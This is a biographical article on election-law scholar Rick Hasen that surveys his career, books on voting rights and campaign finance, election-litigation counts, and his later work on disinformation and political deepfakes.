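# Rick Hasen: Career and Work in Election Law, Disinformation and AI

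## Education, teaching posts and the institutions he built

Richard L. (Rick) Hasen is an American legal scholar who specializes in election law, which covers voting, districting, campaign money, parties and election disputes. He teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he holds the Gary T. Schwartz chair in law and runs the Safeguarding Democracy Project, a program of research and public events on American elections. Most of his books concern voting rules, campaign finance and the Supreme Court. He later made disinformation a main subject, along with deepfakes, which are audio, video or images in which AI makes a person seem to say or do something they did not. He has published since the early 1990s, and AI remains a small part of his published work.

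### Election law before and after Bush v. Gore

In a 1999 essay, Hasen called constitutional law and political science the "very different parents" of election law. The law professor Spencer Overton quotes the phrase in *Political Law* (2013) and says the field first appeared as a defined subject in 1983. He thinks its scholars looked too narrowly by studying mostly US Supreme Court rulings, because legislators, regulators, county clerks and lawyers in private practice make most of the decisions that voters encounter. He adds that judges tend to turn a dispute about how elections work into a contest between one person's right and the state's interest.

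Strict scrutiny is the hardest test US courts apply to a law. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts use the test for many limits on political speech, and they strike down most laws they subject to it.

The 2000 presidential election enlarged the field. The result depended on Florida, where a few hundred votes separated George W. Bush from Al Gore and many counties used punch-card ballots that machines could misread. The Florida Supreme Court ordered a hand recount of ballots on which machines had found no vote for president, but in December the US Supreme Court stopped it in *Bush v. Gore*. The majority held that counties' differing standards for what counted as a vote violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that no time remained for a better count. Bush became president despite losing the national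 popular vote.

Before 2000 few scholars wrote about the mechanics of elections, such as ballot design or recount rules. That year those mechanics helped to settle a presidency, and the equal protection holding in *Bush v. Gore* gave lawyers a new argument to take to court. The argument had little success. Hasen's *The Untimely Death of Bush v. Gore* (2007) examined suits over punch-card voting in two federal appeals courts and concluded that the moment for reform had "come and gone". Election litigation still grew. *Fair Elections During a Crisis* (2020), the report of an expert committee that Hasen chaired, put the number of election lawsuits after 2000 at nearly three times the earlier level and attributed the rise partly to badly drafted laws and unclear or unfair procedures.

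Election law was already treated as its own field before *Bush v. Gore*. The Loyola of Los Angeles Law Review devoted a symposium to it in 1999, a year before the Florida dispute, and Hasen titled his introduction "Election Law at Puberty". An opinion piece in The Hill, however, holds that the field did not exist in the early 1990s and that election lawyering stayed marginal until *Bush v. Gore*. The field did grow after 2000. It had two casebooks (the collections of rulings from which American law students learn) in 2001, and by 2013 Overton counted four, as well as a list of more than 100 professors who taught the subject.

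Hasen also had a minor role in the Florida dispute. In *Bush v. Gore and the Future of Equal Protection Law in Elections* (2001), he disclosed that he had been an unpaid consultant to Gore's legal team on questions about the Miami-Dade County recount. Readers of his later work on partisan fights over election rules may want to keep that in mind.

### Degrees and posts

Hasen earned a BA in Middle Eastern studies, with highest honors, from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1986. He then earned three degrees at UCLA: an MA in political science in 1988, a law degree (JD) in 1991 and a PhD in political science in 1992. From 1991 to 1992 he clerked for Judge David R. Thompson of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. After that he handled civil appeals at Horvitz and Levy, a law firm in Encino, California.

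Hasen began teaching at Chicago-Kent College of Law, where he worked from 1994 to 1997. According to his UCLA Law faculty profile, *Richard L. Hasen*, he taught at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles from 1998 to 2011 and received a named chair there in 2005. From 2011 to 2022 he taught at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where he held a Chancellor's professorship in law and political science. He had twice been a visiting professor at UCLA before he joined its faculty on July 1, 2022, and he holds a law chair and a courtesy appointment in political science there.

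The two kinds of training let him treat a legal question as partly a question of fact. When someone challenges a campaign finance law as too broad, a court has to decide whether it catches too much legitimate speech, which depends on how much such speech there is. Hasen's 2001 article "Measuring Overbreadth" is about using empirical evidence to answer that question for laws aimed at "sham issue advocacy", campaign advertising presented as discussion of issues. In 2006 he and the political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and Betsy Sinclair wrote about the ballot order effect, the advantage a candidate gains from a high place on the ballot paper, and about the use of such evidence in court. In an early article he also borrowed from economics to build a "public choice" model of judging, which treats judges as people with interests of their own.

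Hasen has also taught subjects outside election law. UCI Law's *Richard L. Hasen*, a profile from his Irvine years, lists courses in contracts, torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), remedies and statutory interpretation, alongside election law and an undergraduate course on campaign finance.

### The Election Law Journal and the Election Law Blog

Hasen built his first lasting institution, the Election Law Journal, with Daniel Lowenstein, a UCLA law professor who wrote the first modern textbook on election law. UCLA Law's *Daniel Lowenstein is honored for his pathbreaking career in election law* quotes a section of the Association of American Law Schools, which credited Lowenstein with a role in "inaugurating the field". Hasen reviewed the textbook for a legal education journal in 1996 and co-wrote the second edition, published in 2001. The two men became founding co-editors of the quarterly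 that same year, and Hasen stayed in the role until 2010.

The Election Law Journal describes itself as the first journal devoted to election law. It covers redistricting, campaign finance, voting technology, ballot access, lobbying and contested elections, and is intended for political scientists and consultants as much as for lawyers. Marc Meredith of the University of Pennsylvania is its current editor-in-chief.

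The journal was peer reviewed, unlike most American law journals. In other disciplines, experts advise editors on whether to publish a manuscript, but in American law, students usually decide. Times Higher Education's *US law reviews' dirty game* (2015) reported that law students review submissions at almost all general law reviews and more than half of specialized ones, and that older students choose these reviewers by their first-year grades. *The Path of the Law Review*, a study of how the student-run model took hold and survived, finds that faculty are its harshest critics and most often call for replacing it with peer review.

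The difference matters in practice for election law because a second-year law student can follow an argument about precedent but has little basis for judging a statistical estimate of how an identification rule affects turnout. Student editors may also have helped keep the field narrow. Overton observes that a focus on Supreme Court decisions appealed to these editors, whom young scholars needed in order to publish. The Election Law Journal gave scholars a place to publish other kinds of work, but it did not replace the student-run reviews. Hasen, its founder, continued to publish major articles in those at Harvard, Stanford and Yale.

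The Election Law Blog covers news that moves too fast for a quarterly, such as a court order that changes the rules a week before a vote. In a post for the blog's tenth anniversary, Hasen (2013) dates its start to February 18, 2003, and reprints the first entry. In that entry, he told readers not to expect a ruling that day on McCain-Feingold, the 2002 campaign finance law, because snow had closed the courthouse in Washington. In ten years he posted more than 40,000 items, or about eleven a day, and the blog drew some 3.2 million page views, or fewer than 900 a day. Its audience was small by the standards of political media, but specialized. Hasen described the blog's purpose as sharing information and opinion and giving contested ideas a forum. Other scholars now post there too. In 2015 the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, named the blog to its hall of fame for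 legal blogs. Hasen also founded an email discussion list for the field, which he managed with Lowenstein.

### The 2020 committee and the two centers

The journal and the blog serve people who already follow election law. From 2020, Hasen put more of his effort into organizations that try to influence what officials, journalists and technology companies do before an election. This shift is close to the broadening that Overton had asked for.

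The first was the 25-member Ad Hoc Committee for 2020 Election Fairness and Legitimacy, which Hasen chaired. He convened it at Irvine around a conference that opened on February 28, 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic closed most campuses. Its members included law professors, political scientists, civil rights lawyers, a former Facebook security chief and a scholar from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. The committee's report, *Fair Elections During a Crisis*, came out on April 28 and made fourteen recommendations on law, media, politics and technology.

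The Ad Hoc Committee for 2020 Election Fairness and Legitimacy asked states to handle absentee ballots in ways that would reduce large swings in the count after election night. It also called for audits of the results and for paper ballots or another record that voters could check. It urged election law scholars to agree in advance on how to resolve a disputed presidential count, including the unclear parts of the Electoral Count Act, which governs how Congress receives the states' electoral votes. UCI Law's release on *Fair Elections During a Crisis* (2020) highlighted the advice that the media tell the public early that counting mail ballots takes time and that margins may change during the count, especially in states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan.

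That was good foresight. News organizations took four days to call the 2020 race, and the fight over electoral votes ended in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Many people still took the slow count as a sign of fraud despite the warnings, though nobody can say how many more would have done so without them.

Those events led Hasen to launch the Fair Elections and Free Speech Center at Irvine in July 2021 with David Kaye, a former United Nations monitor for freedom of expression. UCI Law (2021) described the center's task as studying threats to democratic government that digital media make worse and finding ways to counter them. The center started from a tension that runs through Hasen's later work, which is that elections need free speech but people can also use it to undermine them. Its first speakers included the chief election officers of Georgia, a Republican, and Michigan,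 a Democrat. Its opening program included a conference on election subversion, which means replacing the true result with a false one, for example by refusing to certify the winner. A series on disinformation, the subject of Hasen's book *Cheap Speech* (2022), came next.

A year later he moved to UCLA. On July 7, 2022, six days after his appointment took effect, the law school announced the Safeguarding Democracy Project. UCLA Law (2022) quotes him calling January 6 "the opening salvo of a concerted effort to subvert our electoral system". The project largely continued the Irvine center, and more than half of its 47 original advisers had sat on the earlier board. The new advisers included Bob Bauer, who had led Barack Obama's campaign lawyers; Ben Ginsberg, who had led Mitt Romney's; and J. Michael Luttig, a retired federal judge appointed by President George H. W. Bush.

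The Safeguarding Democracy Project aims to ensure that "all eligible voters, and only eligible voters" can cast a vote, that officials count it accurately, and that the winner takes office peacefully. The phrase about eligibility, which the 2020 committee had also used, addresses concerns in both parties, since Democrats tend to worry about eligible voters being kept from voting and Republicans about ineligible people voting. The project holds conferences and webinars, publishes reports and files legal briefs. In October 2022 it joined a Stanford program to debate whether social media companies should readmit Donald Trump. A year later it held a conference on whether the Fourteenth Amendment barred him from office. Because its events so often concern Trump, the project needs advisers from both parties if Republicans are to listen to it.

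It also covers other subjects. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, it ran sessions on mail voting, voting machines, redistricting and the ways a loser can contest a result. Of roughly fifty events it listed between August 2022 and mid-2026, one had AI in its title. It also published 24 recommendations for the 2024 elections, addressed to officials, journalists, social media companies and the public (UCLA Law, 2023). With Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, it surveyed federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors, and reported that the rule of law had fallen to its lowest level in at least a decade. This was the first survey of its kind, so the comparison with earlier years presumably relies on respondents' memories.

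### Television, tort law and honors

Hasen was an election law analyst for CNN in 2020 and for NBC News and MSNBC in 2022 and 2024. In 2013, the National Law Journal named him one of the 100 most influential lawyers in America.

Hasen's largest recent project was on tort law, not voting. He and Douglas Laycock, emeritus professor at the Universities of Texas and Virginia, were the reporters, the scholars in charge of the drafting, for the American Law Institute's Restatement volume on tort remedies. The volume covers what an injured person can get once a court has found someone liable, including compensation, punitive damages and an order to stop the harm. The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, elected Hasen a member in 2009. Its Restatements set out the law of a subject in clear rules for judges to use. They become binding only when a court adopts them, as courts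 often do.

In 2019, the American Law Institute began work on its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), which its members approved on May 18, 2026. When a court estimates the future earnings that an injury has cost a child, it may rely on averages for the child's sex or race, which can mean a smaller award for a girl than for a boy with the same injury. The *Restatement* would end that practice. Hawaii's Supreme Court had already adopted the draft's approach to punitive damages. The approved drafts stand as the institute's position until the official volume appears.

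That same spring, a Supreme Court justice cited Hasen's 2025 Yale Law Journal article on the stagnation of election law, according to UCLA Law's *Rick Hasen is cited in a Supreme Court opinion on voting rights* (2026). In April he had won one of the 223 Guggenheim Fellowships awarded for 2026. According to UCLA Law's *Rick Hasen wins a Guggenheim Fellowship to bolster his work* (2026), the fellowship will support a history, *Unbent Arc: The Rise and Decline of American Democracy 1964–2024*, which Princeton University Press plans to publish in 2028.

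## Books and research on voting, campaign money and the courts

In several books on elections, Hasen argues about what the Constitution protects or ought to protect. Critics can find gaps in these arguments, but statistics cannot prove them right or wrong. In other work, his evidence comes from counting lawsuits and reconstructing elections that went badly. Counts can show that something changed and roughly when, but they are much weaker evidence of why it changed or whether the change did harm.

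Two of Hasen's books are about the Supreme Court. In *The Supreme Court and Election Law* (2003), he argued that judges should enforce a small core of equality rights and leave more contested ideas of equality to legislatures. *The Justice of Contradictions* (2018) is a study of Justice Antonin Scalia, who promised to decide cases by the words of a law and the original meaning of the Constitution. Hasen thinks Scalia applied those methods unevenly, often in ways that suited his politics.

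### Political equality and campaign money

American law on campaign money starts from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Supreme Court held that government may limit money in politics to prevent corruption, but it called an interest in political equality "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". The Court seemed to soften its stance on equality in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), when it let a state stop corporations from spending their general funds on campaigns, reasoning that great corporate wealth distorts politics.

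*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) overruled *Austin*. As Hasen explained in *Fixing Washington* (2012), the majority narrowed the definition of corruption to something close to bribery, so that selling access or influence no longer counted. It also held that spending independent of a candidate cannot corrupt.

Many reformers responded by looking for a broader definition of corruption. In *Plutocrats United* (2016), Hasen argued that they should instead openly defend limits on campaign money as a way to protect political equality. In a summary of the book, Hasen (2016) half-joked that he had written it for one reader, Justice Elena Kagan. She had expressed doubts about *Austin* as a professor, and later, as the government's lawyer in *Citizens United*, she defended the limits on corporate spending and lost.

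The argument begins with two imaginary lotteries, which the reviewer Ryan Pevnick describes in *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*. In one, the winner picks a district's representative. Every citizen gets a free ticket, but people, companies and unions can buy more. The other lottery has two draws. Each citizen has one ticket for the first draw, and the winner chooses between the parties' policy proposals. Tickets for the second draw are for sale, and its winner may block or change the chosen policy.

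Almost everyone would reject both lotteries. Hasen argues that the reason for rejecting them, that wealth should not buy a bigger share of political power, also applies to unlimited campaign spending. If he is right, equality can be the compelling interest that strict scrutiny requires. He accepts that limits may still go too far by stifling debate, protecting incumbents or favoring the owners of newspapers and television stations.

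His proposal therefore combines public money with generous caps. Each voter would get a $100 voucher to give to candidates, parties or interest groups. Nobody could spend more than $25,000 on a single election, or more than $500,000 on all elections in a two-year cycle.

Hasen also finds an inconsistency among conservatives who accept the *Citizens United* majority's reasoning that citizens should decide for themselves which speakers deserve a hearing. They usually still support the ban on foreign money in American campaigns. Pevnick agrees that the two positions are inconsistent.

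But Pevnick thinks the lotteries don't prove enough to support Hasen's argument. A winning ticket gives its holder official power, like a voter's or a legislator's, whereas a billionaire who pays for advertisements still has to persuade people who hold that power, and may fail. Pevnick adds that some unequal influence is harmless, such as what a law professor gains by making a good argument. The caps would also let a rich donor spend 5,000 times the value of a voucher, which is odd for a principle of roughly equal power.

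The distinction between official power and persuasion seriously weakens the analogy, but it weakens the proposal less, because a reformer could defend the same vouchers and caps on the narrower ground that citizens should have an equal *opportunity* for influence. Pevnick mentions that alternative, though he has doubts about it.

*Plutocrats Protected*, a Law & Liberty review by a lawyer who brings free speech cases without charge, makes the more practical objection that enforcing a $500,000 cap would require auditing every group with a connection to elections. It adds that rich donors can pay for accountants and lawyers that newcomers can't afford, and that a $100 voucher doesn't help someone who wants to start a political committee.

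Hasen answered one libertarian critic that year, the law professor Derek Muller. In *Campaign-Finance Law, the State of Nature, and the Nirvana Fallacy*, published by Law & Liberty, Hasen objected that the editors had built the libertarian answer into their question by asking Muller to choose between regulating how people form opinions and letting opinions form freely. He wanted instead to start from a society committed to both free markets and political equality.

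### The dispute with Lawrence Lessig

Hasen's sharpest disagreement over campaign money was with an ally, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Lessig argued in *Republic, Lost* (2011) that even if all its members are honest, Congress suffers from "dependence corruption" because it depends on a small number of funders when it should depend on the people.

Hasen replied that this was not corruption in any sense the Supreme Court accepts. Part of it was the distortion argument from *Austin*, which Chief Justice John Roberts had described as an equality argument in disguise. The rest was a complaint about rent-seeking, meaning lobbying for laws that enrich a client at the public's expense. Hasen thought courts might accept that second concern as a reason to restrict fundraising by lobbyists, but he was "extremely skeptical" that it would lead them to uphold limits on independent spending.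 He also doubted that money was Washington's main problem and put more weight on partisan polarization.

Hasen and Lessig also disagreed about tactics. Lessig hoped to win over conservative judges with evidence of what the Constitution's framers meant by corruption. Hasen called the idea a distraction that gave people "false hope", in an exchange that Blackman (2013) reproduced in *More on Lessig, Rosen, Originalism, and McCutcheon*.

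*Corrupt and Unequal, Both* (Lessig, 2015) rejected the choice between calling the system corrupt and calling it unequal. Of the 325 uses of the word "corruption" by the framers that Lessig collected, only six referred to an exchange of favors, and 57 percent described institutions, not individuals. He compared modern fundraising to the Democratic primaries of 1920s Texas, where a state law barred Black voters from taking part. Lessig argued that candidates now have to win a "Green Primary" for money before they can compete for votes. In 2014 the top 100 donors gave almost as much as the bottom 4.75 million. He considered the system corrupt because it denies citizens an equal part in the money primary.

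Hasen noted on his blog that Lessig was "coming closer to my position". That seems fair, since both men wanted vouchers, which Hasen had proposed as early as 1996, and Lessig conceded that even his own definition of corruption could not justify the law struck down in *Citizens United*. They still differed in their guesses about which argument a future Court would accept.

Hasen's candor may have worked against him. He said in his 2003 book that *Austin* rested on equality, not corruption, and Lessig observes that the Court agreed with him when it overruled the decision. Larry Norden, in a review excerpted on the Election Law Blog, suggested that a liberal majority could return to earlier majorities' broader view of corruption without fully adopting Hasen's theory.

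No such majority formed. Scalia died a month after *Plutocrats United* appeared, but Donald Trump filled his seat and two others. The Court, which Hasen had counted as 5–4 against most limits on campaign money, became more conservative.

### A constitutional right to vote

At the end of *Plutocrats United* (2016), Hasen warned reformers not to waste their energy on constitutional amendments that could not pass. He later proposed a constitutional amendment to protect the right to vote in *A Real Right to Vote* (2024).

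The book starts from the fact that no clause in the US Constitution gives citizens the right to vote. Mostajo (2025), reviewing it for a Mexican journal, notes that the Constitution mentions the right five times, each time to forbid states to deny it on a ground such as race, sex or age. Without such a clause, judges have weighed the burden a voting rule imposes against the state's reasons for it. *A Statutory Right to Vote* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, finds that federal courts have been reluctant to use this test to protect voters.

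Hasen's amendment would state an affirmative right to vote and protect minority voters. It would also require automatic voter registration paired with national voter identification, a combination that offers something to each party. It would set out how judges should weigh a voter's interest against the state's, so that they resolve disputes over onerous rules in the voter's favor. Hasen left out partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor a party, because he considers it a separate and harder problem. He also left out national nonpartisan election administration, which he favors but considers a nonstarter.

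The obvious objection is that the amendment will never pass. It needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states, and Democrats cannot get even an ordinary voting bill through Congress. In *Dare to Dream* (2024), Dan Tokaji, who co-wrote an election law casebook with Hasen, compared him to Don Quixote. In *Going Big on Election Reform* (2024), Bruce Cain considered the amendment even less likely to pass than the stalled bill and preferred to test reforms in the states first.

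Hasen replied to them in *A Surreal Right to Vote* (2024). He concedes the point about the near future but is thinking in terms of decades, as the campaigners for women's suffrage had to. In the meantime, he says, a campaign would raise public awareness and might lead to better protection of voting rights in state constitutions. He explains his change of heart by admitting that he has gradually lost faith in the courts.

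Hasen's answer is reasonable up to a point, but he is hoping for the benefits along the way and offers little evidence for them. Michael Waldman raised a harder objection, that judges would still have to enforce the amendment. Hasen replies that detailed, mandatory language would restrain hostile judges better than the vague wording of earlier amendments. But the Fifteenth Amendment barred racial discrimination in voting in fairly plain words in 1870, and southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting for much of the next century. Hasen himself says the Court has often failed to protect voters even where a fair reading of the Constitution required it.

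In *Some skepticism about (and some promise for) a constitutional right to vote* (2024), Muller objected that federal courts would either micromanage local elections or read the amendment to mean very little. He preferred a federal statute limited to registration and identification. Hasen thought such a statute would achieve much less, since it would leave other burdens on voters in place and do nothing to restrain the courts. Wilfred Codrington wanted the amendment to cover gerrymandering too. He argued that if a state may discriminate by party but not by race, it will defend racial discrimination as partisanship. Hasen said he was open to that change.

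### The voting wars

In *The Voting Wars* (2012), Hasen turned from what the law should be to what had happened since Florida. His name for the partisan fights over election rules after 2000 comes from this book. He built it largely from case histories, and an article for the Federal Bar Association (2012) lists several of the same period:

- In 2004, a fight over party challengers at Ohio polling places ended with an opinion from a Supreme Court justice early on the morning of Election Day.
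- In 2006, electronic machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote for Congress on some 18,000 ballots.
- In Minnesota, Norm Coleman and Al Franken went to court over the result of a US Senate race.
- In 2010, lawyers in Alaska argued over misspelled write-in votes for Senator Lisa Murkowski.

Case histories like these show how an election can fail. A confusing ballot or a vague counting rule does no visible harm until the margin is small, and then it can decide who wins. Because Hasen chose disputes that had already made the news, these cases cannot show how often elections fail. He did address how common one kind of fraud is, and found very little voting by noncitizens.

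In *Election Meltdown*, published in February 2020, Hasen named four dangers to the coming presidential election: voter suppression, incompetence in some election offices, dirty tricks by foreign or domestic actors, and inflammatory talk of stolen or rigged elections. He did not foresee the pandemic. Mazo (2020) wrote in *Voting During a Pandemic* that it arrived when American elections were already under threat.

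Talk of stolen elections did the most damage of the four that year. MIT's *Post-Election Litigation Analysis and Summaries* counted 82 lawsuits between Election Day and January 6, excluding those over a Georgia Senate runoff. Republican plaintiffs filed 80 of the 82. Trump and his allies failed to overturn the result. In December 2020 Hasen praised the judges and officials of both parties who had "courageously held the line", but predicted that the false claims of fraud would become the excuse for new restrictions on voting.

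### What the lawsuit counts can prove

Hasen has counted election lawsuits since the early 2000s, with figures that go back to 1996. His method is simple. Hasen described searching for cases in which the word "election" appears close to the word "challenge", then removing those that obviously have nothing to do with election law. The search takes in disputes over ballot access, campaign money and district lines as well as voting rules. These are the main results, from his updates of 2020, in *Why Trump and the RNC are spending $10 million*, and 2023:

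| Period | Cases a year |
|---|---|
| 1996–1999 (average) | 94 |
| After *Bush v. Gore*, through 2018 (average) | 270 |
| 2017–2018 (average) | 339 |
| 2018 alone | 394 |
| 2021–2022 (average) | 257.5 |

In a 2022 research note, Hasen put the 2020 election litigation rate almost 26 percent above the 2016 rate, the highest since at least 1996. He left open whether the record was an aberration, the question in the note's title. *Election Litigation Rates Are Soaring* (2022), a release from the journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, cautions that a great many suits concerned the pandemic and that Trump and his allies filed many more to overturn the result.

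The rate then fell between the midterm periods of 2017–18 and 2021–22. Hasen reported a drop of almost 19 percent, though the two averages he gives imply about 24 percent. The drop is surprising because states redrew their districts after the 2020 census, and new maps usually bring lawsuits. He warned that the decline might not last because the parties were raising more money for litigation.

A keyword search will miss some relevant cases and include some irrelevant ones. These errors affect the totals more than the trend, provided they stay about the same from year to year. The baseline is also short, covering four years and only one presidential election. Still, these problems would not easily explain a near tripling.

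Other counts of election lawsuits vary widely, depending on their definitions. Democracy Docket's *The Most Litigated Election Ever*, from an outlet founded by the Democratic lawyer Marc Elias, counts 82 voting and election suits in 2020 and 228 in 2024, nearly three times as many. But Hassan and Glaun (2020) found more than 400 election cases in 2020 before the election had taken place. The State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin also puts the peak in 2020, with nearly as many filings in 2024. Because 2024 had no pandemic and no campaign to overturn the presidential result, the high number of filings that year suggests that heavy litigation has outlasted the unusual conditions of 2020.

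Hasen offers three causes for the rise in election lawsuits, none of which requires elections to have become less fair. Parties have learned that rules can decide close races. The Supreme Court dislikes late changes to election rules, so lawyers sue earlier. A 2014 change in federal law let parties raise separate money for lawsuits, which gave both sides more to spend. Hasen wrote that "we really do not know" whether the suits change results.

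Some lawsuits are also a sign that the system works. A voter whom a county has wrongly removed from the rolls needs a court, and Hasen likewise says that discouraging well-founded suits denies people justice. A tally of lawsuits gives that voter's case the same weight as a baseless attempt to cancel an election. The figures are good evidence that the parties now routinely fight over rules in court. Other evidence, such as audits, turnout studies and the rulings themselves, is needed to judge whether eligible people can vote and officials count votes honestly.

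### Election subversion and the stagnation of election law

After January 6, Hasen's main worry shifted from rules that make voting harder to election subversion. In a 2022 article for the Harvard Law Review Forum, he described three ways it could happen. State legislatures could override the voters' choice for president. Election officials could break the rules when running or counting the vote. Private groups could use violence or disruption to stop the voting, the count or the transfer of power.

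Congress and the Court have since made the first of these harder. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 tightened the procedure for electoral votes, and in *Moore v. Harper* (2023) the justices rejected the most extreme version of a theory that might have let legislatures ignore the voters. The 2024 election did not test these protections much, because Trump won and his opponent conceded.

Hasen brought these concerns together in *The Stagnation, Retrogression, and Potential Pro-Voter Transformation of U.S. Election Law*, published in the Yale Law Journal in March 2025. He opens by remarking that the field is "in something of a funk". He uses "stagnation" to mean that courts have stopped extending voting rights, Congress rarely passes important election laws, and scholars have produced few new ideas about what election law is for. His term "retrogression" refers to people again having to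 defend basics such as an honest count and a peaceful transfer of power.

One of his examples is an emergency order from August 2024, a few weeks before early voting began. The Supreme Court let Arizona refuse to register anyone who used the state's registration form, rather than the federal one, without proof of citizenship. The Court normally tells federal judges not to change the rules so close to an election, and Hasen concludes that it applies this principle only when doing so hurts voters. A defender of the order could answer that the justices were restoring a state law that a lower court had blocked. One case cannot settle whether he is right, but Hasen discusses it alongside rulings on the Voting Rights Act, gerrymandering and campaign money that mostly favor states over voters.

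His remedy is a "pro-voter" approach with five principles: easy registration and voting for all eligible people, votes of equal weight, access to accurate information, peaceful recognition of the winners, and a fair distribution of political power among social groups. He expects little help from the courts and more from state ballot initiatives and legislation. He also questions the common view among his colleagues that stronger parties protect democracy, since Trump took over one of them. *Democracy's Distrust*, a later essay in the same journal, builds on his account and argues that the Roberts Court systematically puts people who hold or seek power ahead of voters.

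The article also contained a warning about the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the main federal law against racial discrimination in voting. In 2023 the Court had voted 5–4 to apply the act to Alabama's congressional map, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in the majority, had left room for a new constitutional challenge. In late April 2026 the Court ruled against the act's supporters in another redistricting case.

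Hasen's response was much angrier than his academic prose. UCLA Law lists three opinion pieces in two days, two of them in Slate. One headline called the decision "the Worst Ruling in a Century", and another referred to "The Slaying of the Voting Rights Act by the Coward Samuel Alito". Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Hasen's. The first headline's claim is also debatable, since the past century includes *Korematsu* (1944), in which the Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

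If Hasen is right about the damage, the ruling helps his case against the reviewers who preferred statutes to an amendment, because the justices had weakened the strongest voting statute there was. It also supports Waldman's doubt that these judges would enforce an amendment. *Unbent Arc*, the history Hasen is writing for Princeton, has an announced span of 1964, the year before Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, to 2024, two years before the ruling.

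## How disinformation and deepfakes entered his work

Hasen came to disinformation through an older legal question, whether a state may punish a candidate for lying. Courts had disagreed about it for years before *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which a man had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime. Hasen concluded from the decision that most broad state bans on lying in campaigns should now be struck down. He summarized his reading on the Election Law Blog in *A Constitutional Right to Lie in Campaigns and Elections?*, the abstract of a 2013 law review article.

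He thought some narrower laws could survive. A state could ban false statements about how to vote, such as a wrong date. An election office could refuse false statements that candidates submit for official ballot materials, and a jury could punish someone who knowingly or recklessly defamed a candidate. He found lies that defame nobody but may win votes harder, such as a candidate's false claim on a poster that she is already a judge. He expected courts to protect such lies. His remedies were replies from opponents and the press, and a government "truth commission" that could declare a claim false before the election, subject to review by judges.

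### From Volokh's cheap speech to Hasen's

By 2018 Hasen was asking more broadly how the internet had affected the information voters get. He took the phrase "cheap speech" from Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar who taught at UCLA for years. Volokh (1995), in *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do*, started from the complaint that the rich find it easier to speak than the poor, because publishers back only what they expect to sell and distributors have limited shelf space. He expected computer networks to make speaking much cheaper. He wrote that they would "democratize the information marketplace" and make it more diverse. He reprinted the passage in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025) to see what he had got right and wrong.

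Hasen called Volokh's article "remarkably prescient" in his own *Cheap Speech and What It Has Done (to American Democracy)* (2018). Volokh had foreseen streaming services, reading tablets and the end of newspapers' classified advertising, but Hasen thought he had missed the political harm. Corrupt officials have less to fear when local papers close, and parties lose the power to keep demagogues out when candidates can reach voters directly. Hasen looked mainly outside government for remedies, to platforms, fact-checkers and subsidies for local investigative reporting. He did not want courts to rebuild First Amendment law, because it also protects people from censors who claim to be fighting fake news.

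In a 2022 New York Times essay, excerpted on the Election Law Blog, he gave the phrase a second meaning, writing that the information environment had also become "cheap" in the sense that it favors speech of little value. The two accounts are compatible, since Volokh was predicting who would get to speak and Hasen is worried about what listeners end up knowing. Hasen's case that cheap speech is to blame is stronger for the changes in newspapers than for polarization, which was growing in the United States well before social media.

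### The 2020 argument

Hasen (2020) brought AI into his argument in *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices*, which he first gave as a lecture at Saint Louis University in October 2019. He starts from what he calls a "post-truth" era, by which he means that Americans disagree about basic facts and no longer share an arbiter most of them would trust, not that objective truth has ceased to exist. In a Pew survey he cites, three-quarters of Democrats but 26 percent of Republicans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. He blames the distance between the parties and the decline of the news business, which laid off or offered buyouts to about 3,000 American journalists in the first five months of 2019.

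Deepfakes then make things worse. Hasen follows the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who thinks the greater danger of misinformation is that people will discount everything they see, true or false, rather than that they will be fooled. To explain how this could happen, Hasen borrows the "market for lemons", a 1970 model by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers of used cars can't tell a good car from a bad one (a lemon), so they offer less to allow for the risk. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who stop selling. Lemons then make up more of the market, and the price falls again.

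An invented example shows how the model could apply to news. Suppose viewers would pay 10 cents for a video clip they knew was genuine and nothing for a fake, but can't tell them apart. If 90 of 100 clips are genuine, viewers will pay 9 cents for any clip. Half the genuine clips come from newsrooms that need 4 cents a clip to cover their costs and half from newsrooms that need 6 cents, so all the newsrooms survive. Then deepfakes become easy to make, and 90 fakes circulate alongside the 90 genuine clips. Viewers now pay 5 cents, and the newsrooms that need 6 cents close. That leaves 45 genuine clips out of 135, so the price drops to 3.3 cents and the other newsrooms close too, even though no viewer has mistaken a fake for a genuine clip.

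The reputations of real news outlets ought to slow this spiral, but they can make a video credible only to people who trust the outlet. Hasen conceded that large dealers and online information had partly solved the problem for used cars, but he had seen no equivalent for misinformation.

The same doubt helps politicians caught in genuine recordings, because the more fakes people expect, the more easily a liar can dismiss a real recording. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Hasen's example is the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which Donald Trump bragged in 2005 about groping women. The Washington Post published it a month before the 2016 election, and Trump apologized. A year later, according to the New York Times, he told a senator and an adviser that the tape was not authentic. Hasen finds it hard to know whether anyone believed this, and notes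 that Trump apparently never made the claim in public, but he expects the tactic to work better for future candidates.

### What a state may ban

A ban on political lies might have to survive strict scrutiny. Hasen thinks the compelling interest is easy to show, because democracy depends on voters' access to truthful political information. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because someone in government would have to decide what is true. Trump as president routinely called ordinary reporting "fake news", and an agency under such a leader could use the power against his critics.

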